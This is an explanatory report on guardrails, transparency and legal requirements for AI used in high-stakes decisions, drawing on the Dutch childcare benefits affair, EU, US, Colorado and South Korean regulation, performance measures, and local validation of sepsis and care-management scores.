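# Guardrails and transparency requirements for AI in high-stakes decisions

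## What the guardrails are and who is responsible for them

A high-stakes decision is one with serious effects on a person's health, liberty, income or access to essential services. Many doctors, insurers, banks, employers and public agencies now use AI systems to make such decisions. The system may estimate the likelihood of a disease, a missed loan payment or a false claim, or it may draft a written recommendation. A guardrail is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, catches or corrects harmful outputs of such a system in use. Some guardrails are software, such as a block on cases the system cannot handle. Others are duties for people, such as testing the system before relying on it or giving reasons to a refused applicant. Transparency requirements belong with these guardrails because nobody can check or contest an output without knowing where it came from.

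### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of what working or studying parents spend on registered day care, from a third for high earners up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards, so a parent can owe money back without having done anything wrong. About 583,000 households received the benefit when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on the scheme in 2020.

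The tax authority, which ran the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications and renewals for the risk that they were inaccurate, and civil servants reviewed the high scorers by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. The model also adjusted itself from experience, without a programmer making the changes. Civil servants who reviewed a flagged file could not see what information had produced the score. Parents' payments stopped as soon as their files were selected for review. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of dual-nationality data, which it judged "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority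 2.75M euros*.

Officials could apply the next rules with or without a score. They could end the benefit and reclaim everything already paid because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt came to more than €3,000, they added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking it, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received the most in benefits. Amnesty International also describes a perverse incentive for the tax authority, which had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, whether or not the accusations were correct.

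Stopping benefits and demanding full repayment doesn't require a learning algorithm, and the tax authority had done both for years before it used the model. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), on the findings of a parliamentary inquiry, dates the practice from the mid-2000s to 2019. In 2017 an official, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo stating that stopping the benefits was illegal and that some parents should be compensated. Colleagues discussed the memo but did nothing, and it became public only in 2020 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Palmen has since become the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme. DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports an earlier parliamentary committee's finding that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. Separately from the model,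 the tax authority also kept a blacklist of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

The affair was the result of policy as well as an algorithm. The model influenced who came under suspicion, and did so in a discriminatory way, but policy determined what happened to those people. If the same officials had used a non-discriminatory model under the same rules, they would probably have ruined a different set of families. If they had telephoned parents about the missing signature, the use of nationality would still have been discriminatory, but most of the parents would have suffered only a minor inconvenience. Amnesty International, whose report is mainly about the model, does not attribute all of the harm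 to it.

The number of families harmed is in dispute. The finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), lists 43,753 recognised victims among 69,577 applicants at 31 December 2025, with an average award of about €40,400. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal emails, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims, which would leave at most about 24,000. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises the story in English. The state secretary called NRC's report incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Neither the ministry's figure nor NRC's shows how many people the model selected, because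 recognition as a victim depends on how officials treated a parent, for example whether they stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case.

Social workers also removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's 2024 inquiry coverage, though that figure does not establish how many removals the debts caused. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

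### Systems that advise, filter or act alone

The harm a wrong output can do depends on what checks come between it and the person affected. An advisory system gives a professional an opinion on a case they are already reviewing, such as a probability of pneumonia shown beside a chest X-ray. The doctor still looks at the X-ray and may disagree.

Systems that rank or filter determine which cases a person sees, or in what order. Employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to move urgent scans up the queue. Their errors are harder to notice when they rank a case too low than when they rank it too high. A recruiter will notice an unsuitable candidate at the top of the list but will never see a good one left at the bottom.

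A system that acts alone refuses the loan or changes the dose before anyone has reviewed the decision. Amnesty International distinguishes "automated" systems, where no human takes part in the decision, from "semi-automated" ones, where a human does. The Dutch model was semi-automated because it chose files for people to review. But payments stopped as soon as a file was selected, so the system affected parents before anyone had reviewed their files. It is safer to classify a system by what happens to the affected person if nobody intervenes.

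### Who answers for what

The same five parties are involved in every setting. The developer builds the system and puts it on the market (the EU AI Act uses the term "provider", and US device law uses "manufacturer"). The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or agency, uses the system in its own decisions. The reviewing professional is the doctor, loan officer or caseworker who sees the output and can still change the outcome. The affected person is the patient, applicant or claimant. The regulator is the public authority that can demand evidence, order changes or impose a penalty.

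The practical reason for distinguishing developers from deployers is that they know different things. A company that sells a diagnostic system knows what data it trained the system on, but not how a hospital's nurses respond to the fortieth alert of a shift. The hospital knows its nurses but may know almost nothing about the training data. It therefore makes sense to hold the developer responsible for what the system can do as delivered, and the deployer for where and on whom it uses the system and what it then does to the people the system flags. In the Dutch affair, the tax authority was both developer and deployer, so there was no outside buyer to ask the developer difficult questions.

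Reviewing professionals can answer for their own judgement only if they have the time, information and authority to exercise it. The Dutch civil servants' authority was dangerous because they could label a parent a fraudster over even a slight error, without being able to see the reasons for the score. Affected people have no duties towards the system, but they are often the first to know that it is wrong, so a deployer that ignores their complaints loses its easiest source of error reports. The data protection authority published its investigation seven years after the model was introduced, and Amnesty International attributes the weak regulatory oversight partly to its division among several bodies.

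### What each guardrail is for

Testing is meant to catch a system that performed well in the developer's setting but performs badly on the deployer's own cases, or on one group among them. Documentation is meant to keep users from applying the system to a purpose or population it was not designed for. The Dutch tax authority did not assess its model's effects on human rights before using it, and its benefits service adopted a privacy impact assessment of the model only in March 2021.

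Even a well-tested system will receive cases outside its competence, and running limits deal with those. The system may abstain, passing the case to a person instead of answering, or the deployer may restrict what actions can follow from an output. A rule against stopping payments on the basis of a score alone would have been a running limit that was easy to adopt.

Human review is meant to catch wrong outputs that the earlier safeguards miss. It fails when the reviewer has no real power to disagree, or has that power but accepts the output despite other evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Explanations address a different problem, which is that nobody can contest a decision when nobody knows the grounds for it. When Dutch parents asked which document was missing or which statement was false, they often got no answer.

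An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone reconstruct and check a particular decision. Without one, a complaint comes down to one person's word against another's. Monitoring is meant to catch a system that worked well at launch but has since become worse because of drift, a change in the cases or in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

Safeguards should come before profiling. In 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, NL Times reports. The tax authority had started profiling without waiting for them.

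### Three meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparency may want facts about the system, reasons for one decision, or records that an inspector can examine. An organisation can supply any one of these and withhold the other two.

Facts about the system include its existence, purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits. Deployers need these facts when they choose a system, and reviewing professionals need them to know when to distrust it. Regulators, journalists and members of parliament use them to ask whether the system should be running at all. In the Dutch case, outsiders could not get meaningful information even on whether the model existed.

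The professional who reviews a decision and the person affected by it want different things from the reasons given for it. A doctor wants to know whether the output rests on sound evidence about this patient, while a claimant wants to know what to correct or dispute. A Dutch parent would not have learned that a signature was missing even if the model's entire code had been published. A clear letter to that parent would not have helped a regulator find out how often the model flagged foreigners.

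Records are for regulators, auditors and courts, and for a deployer investigating a complaint against itself. The dispute over the 20,000 parents is largely about records. Many parents qualified for compensation because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefit without first writing to them. According to NL Times, the Government Audit Service found no reason in 2026 to doubt the accuracy of the dispatch records, but those responsible for the recovery operation had long assumed that the records were incomplete and blocked their use. The state secretary replies, in the letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, that the records prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. The ministry also never recorded this ground for compensation separately. Counting the parents concerned would mean repeating every assessment, including the interview, which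 the state secretary has refused to do. At the minimum award of €30,000 per parent, at least €600 million depends on a question that cannot be answered from the files.

### Four measures of performance

Test reports on such systems use the terms sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and calibration. An invented example can explain them. An agency receives 10,000 applications, 200 of which contain a serious error, and a model flags 1,140 for review.

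| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the model catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it does not flag, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%. Even at these rates, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, is only 14% (160 of 1,140), so about six out of seven people under suspicion have made no serious error.

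The cause is arithmetic. Sound applications are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumbers all the faulty ones. If *p* is the share of cases with a real problem, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 2%, this gives the 14% above. If *p* rises to 20% and the model stays the same, the result is 67%. A general practice can therefore learn very little from a developer's figure that comes from a specialist clinic, where many patients are sick.

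Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true problems but also flags more sound cases, so sensitivity rises while specificity falls. An inspector can also calculate both measures for separate groups. For the Dutch model, the revealing comparison would have been specificity for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, which is the share of correct applications in each group that the model did not flag.

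Calibration measures how well a system's scores, read as probabilities, match how often the condition actually occurs. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A system can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubles every risk, for example, the order of the patients stays the same, and so do sensitivity and specificity if the threshold is doubled too. But a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will now be treating people whose real risk is just over 5%.

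All four measures require reliable knowledge of which cases were really positive. In medicine, a biopsy can sometimes provide it. A benefits agency may have little more than its own officials' earlier decisions, and under the Dutch rules officials could label a parent a fraudster over a missing signature. A model that singled out those parents would have scored as accurate when tested against such decisions.

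## Finding out which rules apply

A deployer can find out which AI rules bind it by asking five questions about each system. Is the system a regulated product, or part of one? Is the decision it is used for listed in a statute? How much does its output influence that decision? Which organisations have the duties? When do those duties start? Most of these laws apply based on what a system is for, not its technology, so the same software can create heavy duties for one organisation and none for another. A deployer has to ask the questions again whenever it uses a system for a new purpose.

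### Regulated products in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its main safety and transparency duties for high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it qualifies if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, diagnostic tests, toys and lifts.

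In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component". The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes components that only add convenience or efficiency. A module that limits a scanner's radiation dose would therefore be a safety component, but one that shows staff when the scanner is free would not.

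The classification of most medical AI doesn't depend on that definition, because the software is itself the product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is normally a device of class IIa or higher if its maker intends it to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Devices in those classes need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. An AI system in those classes therefore meets both conditions and is high-risk. A simple class I device doesn't meet the second condition, because its maker may certify it alone.

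### The dispute over medical devices

Annex I has two sections, and the AI Act applies differently to the products in each. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, in addition to the product law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and the EU is to write equivalent requirements into the product law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament had voted on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices as well, Medical Device Network reported, and many in the industry wanted a single set of rules. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the Act and the medical device law to apply in parallel. Its position prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe.

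In the amending regulation's preamble, the legislators argue that the AI Act should apply alongside the product laws because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and so complements those laws without duplicating them. In one concession to the industry, they required the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where AI Act duties can be limited because a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection.

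Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, argues in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must achieve, because the same requirements would otherwise have moved into device law. That may be right, but the effect on hospitals is less clear. For machinery, the European Union listed the parts of the AI Act that the product law must take over, and the list leaves out Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers. If medical devices moved to Section B on the same terms, those duties could cease to apply to hospitals.

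The question is still open because a second proposal is pending. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023), published in 2025, would revise the device laws and change the list in Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. According to a progress report by the Council of the European Union, the member states began examining it article by article on 23 March 2026, and Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027. Medical devices remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

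### Medical software in the United States

The United States has no general legal category of high-risk AI, so for a hospital the product question is usually the decisive one. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment, cure, mitigation or prevention of disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that advises a health professional about a patient's care. The software must meet four conditions:

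1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
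4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt. A system that finds tumours on scans fails the first, however good its explanations are, and a symptom checker for the public fails the third.

The fourth condition leaves the most room for argument. The FDA explains its reading in the guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The agency still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, reasoning that a professional with minutes to act has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Under the 2022 version, software also generally had to offer the professional a list of options to stay exempt. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided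 that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency can withdraw this enforcement policy without any change in the statute.

### Decisions on a statutory list

The second route to high-risk status in the EU doesn't require a regulated product. Annex III to the AI Act lists uses, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk unless an exception applies. The list includes:

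- recruiting, selecting and managing workers;
- deciding who gets public benefits and services, including health care, and reducing or reclaiming them;
- assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect financial fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance;
- sorting emergency calls and triaging patients in emergency care.

The entry on public benefits would cover a system like the Dutch childcare model if an agency used it to decide whose benefit to stop. The exact wording matters a good deal in borderline cases, and the Commission has been slow to explain it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, with separate parts for general principles, Annex III uses and Annex I products, and accepted comments until 23 June. The drafts give practical examples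 of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. They indicate the Commission's thinking but are not settled law.

Colorado's law is the broadest of the US state laws discussed here. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. It applies to a "consequential decision", meaning a decision about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in any of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision about price or other terms also counts if it is likely to materially limit the person's access. For example, an interest rate so high that it amounts to a refusal could qualify.

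The act then excludes several activities from the list, including advertising, routine scheduling and the use of technology to prevent fraud. An American agency with a model like the Dutch tax authority's might argue that the fraud exclusion covered it. That argument would be weaker once the agency used the model's score to end somebody's benefit, because the list expressly includes eligibility for public benefits.

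South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a third model, which combines a general test with a list of areas. A system is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or basic rights, and if its use falls within a listed area. The areas include health care, medical devices, hiring, loan assessment and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for a service. The Act covers products and decisions in one definition, whereas the EU has two routes with separate dates. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

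### How much influence is enough

In the EU, Article 6(3) exempts a system used in a decision listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type; improve work that a person has already completed; detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment; or prepare the ground for an assessment. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their health, finances or behaviour. Most scores about individuals involve profiling, so a deployer should be sceptical of a vendor who relies on the exception for one. The developer must have a written assessment ready before the system goes on the market, and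 national authorities can demand it.

Under Colorado's test, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor in making it and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses don't count, nor does a tool that summarises a file for a human reader without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. The attorney general's draft rules add a presumption of material influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wants the attorney general to narrow this presumption to the wording of the act.

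California's rules on automated decisions apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, a much higher threshold than Colorado's. Both states' rules take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that to prove a human was involved, a business must show that the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

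Suppose an employer's software gives each job applicant a score out of 100, and a trained recruiter reads every application before deciding. California's rules would not apply, because the recruiter makes the decision. Colorado's act would apply if the scores affected who got an interview. In the EU the system would be high-risk because it evaluates individual applicants, however careful the recruiter was. California's approach rewards employers for real human review, but whether the law applies then depends on how the recruiter works, which a regulator can't easily observe. The EU and Colorado tests are easier to apply from outside.

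### Who has the duties

The EU AI Act places duties on both developers and deployers. Under Article 25, a deployer legally becomes a developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to diagnose patients risks doing the last of these. Under the Act as amended, the original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital should check for such a clause before it starts, because it might otherwise take on all the developer's duties without the information needed to meet them.

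US device law falls mainly on the manufacturer. A hospital that uses an authorised device as intended has far fewer duties under it.

Colorado's act applies to developers and deployers of any size that do business in the state. Zweifel-Keegan notes that this includes non-profit organisations. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. A developer of a general chatbot can fall outside Colorado's act if nobody markets or configures the product for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them.

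The exemptions in Colorado remove most of the health sector, although health care is on the list. The Colorado General Assembly exempted three groups from most or all of the act:

- *Insurers.* An insurer that is subject to Colorado's existing statute on algorithms and predictive models in insurance counts as complying with the new act in its insurance business.
- *Health organisations.* The main duties do not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to their contractors for the services they supply. These organisations include most hospitals, clinics and health insurers. Care providers have the exemption only if they operate from a location in Colorado.
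- *Medical devices.* The main duties do not apply to devices under FDA oversight.

The first two exemptions don't cover employment, so a hospital that screens nurses' job applications with AI has the same duties as any other employer. Hospitals must also give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must disclose more if AI helps determine who gets financial assistance. Businesses that remain fully covered include lenders, landlords, employers and out-of-state telehealth companies that treat Colorado patients.

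The Korean act imposes duties on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it. It treats those who receive these products or services as users, who have no comparable duties. Under that wording, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool for its own doctors looks more like a user than an operator, while a bank that offers automated loan decisions to the public looks like an operator. The Korean category therefore doesn't match the EU's "deployer", so a multinational company can't assume its EU analysis also applies in Korea.

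### Dates and systems already in use

The EU's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Act's separate bans on certain practices have mostly applied since February 2025.

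Some systems, such as medical devices for emergency triage, can be on both lists. Under the amended Act, such a system follows the assessment procedure in the product law, but the article on dates does not specify which of the two deadlines applies. A cautious deployer would plan for the earlier one.

The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the developer lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of the same type and model before that date, so later copies are exempt too. If a company launches a diagnostic system in June 2028, it can sell the unchanged version to new hospitals in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches the same thing in September 2028 must meet them all. The rule also exempts hospitals that use the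 older system from their duties as deployers. It gives developers a reason to launch early and then put off improvements. However, developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

Colorado's act covers consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, with no exception for older systems. A lender with a ten-year-old scoring model therefore has to comply on the same day as one with a new model.

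The detailed rules were still in draft in autumn 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on 11 August 2026, a public hearing on 26 October, and a legal deadline of 1 January 2027 for adopting the final version. A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw complains that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they must follow them, and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that does not bind him later. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

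Colorado's new AI act sets no condition on its 1 January effective date, although the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* says it takes effect then only if the attorney general finishes the rules in time. A deployer would be unwise to count on a delay from unfinished rules or from the courts. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that a suit by the AI company xAI was continuing and that enforcement was suspended, but xAI had brought that suit in April against the 2024 act, which the legislature has since replaced. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date.

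In South Korea the duties already apply, although the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

### Bank models and generative AI

American banks also have guidance from their supervisors on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. From 2011, supervisors expected banks to manage this risk under a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies replaced that letter with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, including models that estimate the likelihood of a missed loan payment.

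SR 26-2 expressly excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. It therefore gives a bank detailed guidance for its credit-scoring model but none for a language model that drafts the recommendation to the loan officer. Lending statutes still apply to a refusal whatever software contributed to it, and Colorado's act does not distinguish between generative and other AI. SR 26-2 is also supervisory guidance that creates no enforceable duties of its own, so falling outside it changes less than falling outside a statute would.

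### Three systems compared

A sepsis score in a hospital's electronic record uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then alerts a nurse. In the EU, the software is high-risk because it is a medical device that a notified body must assess. Under the FDA's interpretation, it is a device in the United States because the nurse has to act too quickly to review the basis of the alert. It may also fail the first condition of the exemption if it analyses signals from a bedside monitor. The FDA authorised one such product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024. Colorado's act exempts the software because it is a device, and normally exempts the hospital too.

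A generative tool that reads a doctor's notes and lists possible conditions, with the passages that support each one, is harder to classify. If its developer intends it for diagnosis, the EU result is the same as for the sepsis score. In the United States, it could meet the first three conditions of the exemption if it reads only text and serves only professionals. The fourth is doubtful because a language model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it arrived at the answer. It is debatable whether a doctor who reads that justification has reviewed the basis for the recommendation. The FDA requested comment on wider questions about generative AI in a 2026 discussion paper. If the tool does qualify for the exemption, it loses Colorado's exemption for devices. A hospital in Denver would still have its own exemption, but an out-of-state telehealth company would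 probably have to comply with Colorado's law.

The third system is an insurer's tool for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The tool compares the doctor's request with the insurer's criteria and recommends approval or refusal. It is not a medical device in the United States, because it is used to decide payment and is not meant to diagnose or treat anyone. In the EU, the rules depend on who runs the scheme. A public health fund falls under the Annex III entry on public benefits and services, and it could hardly use the exception for minor influence, because the tool evaluates individual patients' health. The entry on private health insurance mentions only risk assessment and pricing, so on that wording it does not cover a private insurer's refusal of a particular operation. Colorado's list does include claims decisions, but insurers under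 the state's older insurance statute automatically count as compliant. A refused operation may harm a patient as much as a missed diagnosis, yet of the three systems this one is the most likely to fall outside the general AI laws and be covered only by insurance law.

SR 26-2 concerns none of the three, since no bank is involved. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| System | EU AI Act | US device law | Colorado SB 26-189 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
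|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score in a hospital record | High-risk as a medical device; duties from 2 August 2028 | Device, because the decision is urgent | Exempt as a device; a Colorado hospital is normally exempt too | Probably high-impact; duties on the supplier since 22 January 2026 |
| Generative tool that proposes diagnoses | High-risk if intended for diagnosis; duties from 2 August 2028, or possibly 2 December 2027 if used for emergency triage | Exempt only if it meets all four conditions; the fourth is doubtful | Colorado hospital normally exempt; out-of-state telehealth company probably covered from 1 January 2027 if the tool is not a device | Probably high-impact; duties on the supplier since 22 January 2026 |
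| Insurer's prior authorisation tool | Public scheme: high-risk, duties from 2 December 2027. Private insurer: apparently not on the list | Not a device | On the list, but most health insurers count as compliant or are exempt | Possibly high-impact, as a decision affecting a person's rights; duties since 22 January 2026 if so |

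## Testing a system where it will be used

A hospital that buys a sepsis score also gets the developer's performance figures, which usually come from a few other hospitals. Local validation means testing the system on the deployer's own cases before anyone acts on its outputs. The local results can differ widely from the developer's figures, as American hospitals found with one of their most common sepsis scores.

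### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before any independent evaluation. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

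Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's past records. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and only 12% of alerts were correct. Staff had used the model without noticing how often it was wrong, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge the overall error rate from them.

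Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a co-author of the study accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Those codes record what a hospital charged for and are a poor guide to when a patient became ill.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, while the old version ran unseen on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Still, when the researchers set the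 threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. All four systems had fine-tuned the model, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Why figures change from one site to another

Patients differ between hospitals, even within one network. The first Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network. It did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

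Equipment and software can also affect a system's results. PACS-AI is an open-source platform for running imaging AI in hospitals. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that different versions of a common software library processed images differently and produced inconsistent results.

Working routines can have a larger effect than either. Epic's second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues left them out. If they are counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42% of all sepsis cases. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the share of such patients was 10%.

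Outside tests sometimes come close to a developer's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's models. The index that predicts whether a ward patient will deteriorate had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. The index that predicts death had 0.76, against Epic's 0.89. Results varied so much between sites that a particular hospital could not rely on either average to predict its own. Unfavourable tests may also be less likely to be published, in which case the real averages are lower.

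Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, affects a hospital's alerts just as it affected the hypothetical benefits agency's flags. Suppose two hospitals each use a score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 admissions.

| | 10% of patients have the condition | 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Other patients flagged | 900 | 980 |
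| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

Nearly half of the alerts are correct at the hospital with 10% prevalence. Where prevalence is 2%, only one in seven is correct, so nurses will probably start to ignore them.

### Fixing the use and choosing the outcome

Institutions need to define how they will use a system before they test it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises them to specify the target population, the place in the clinical pathway, the expected benefit, the failures they will not accept and the conditions in which staff should not use the system. For example, a hospital might use a sepsis score for adults on general wards, with each alert sending a nurse to the bedside. If the hospital later uses the score to decide who gets an intensive care bed, it needs to test the score again for that use.

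The deployer then has to choose which outcome counts as a correct prediction. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial score that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra help with managing their care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital with the patients' actual health, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

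The developer had trained the score to predict health spending, as a stand-in for illness. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the score ranked Black patients as less in need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The score predicted spending well for both groups, so testing it against spending would not have exposed the flaw.

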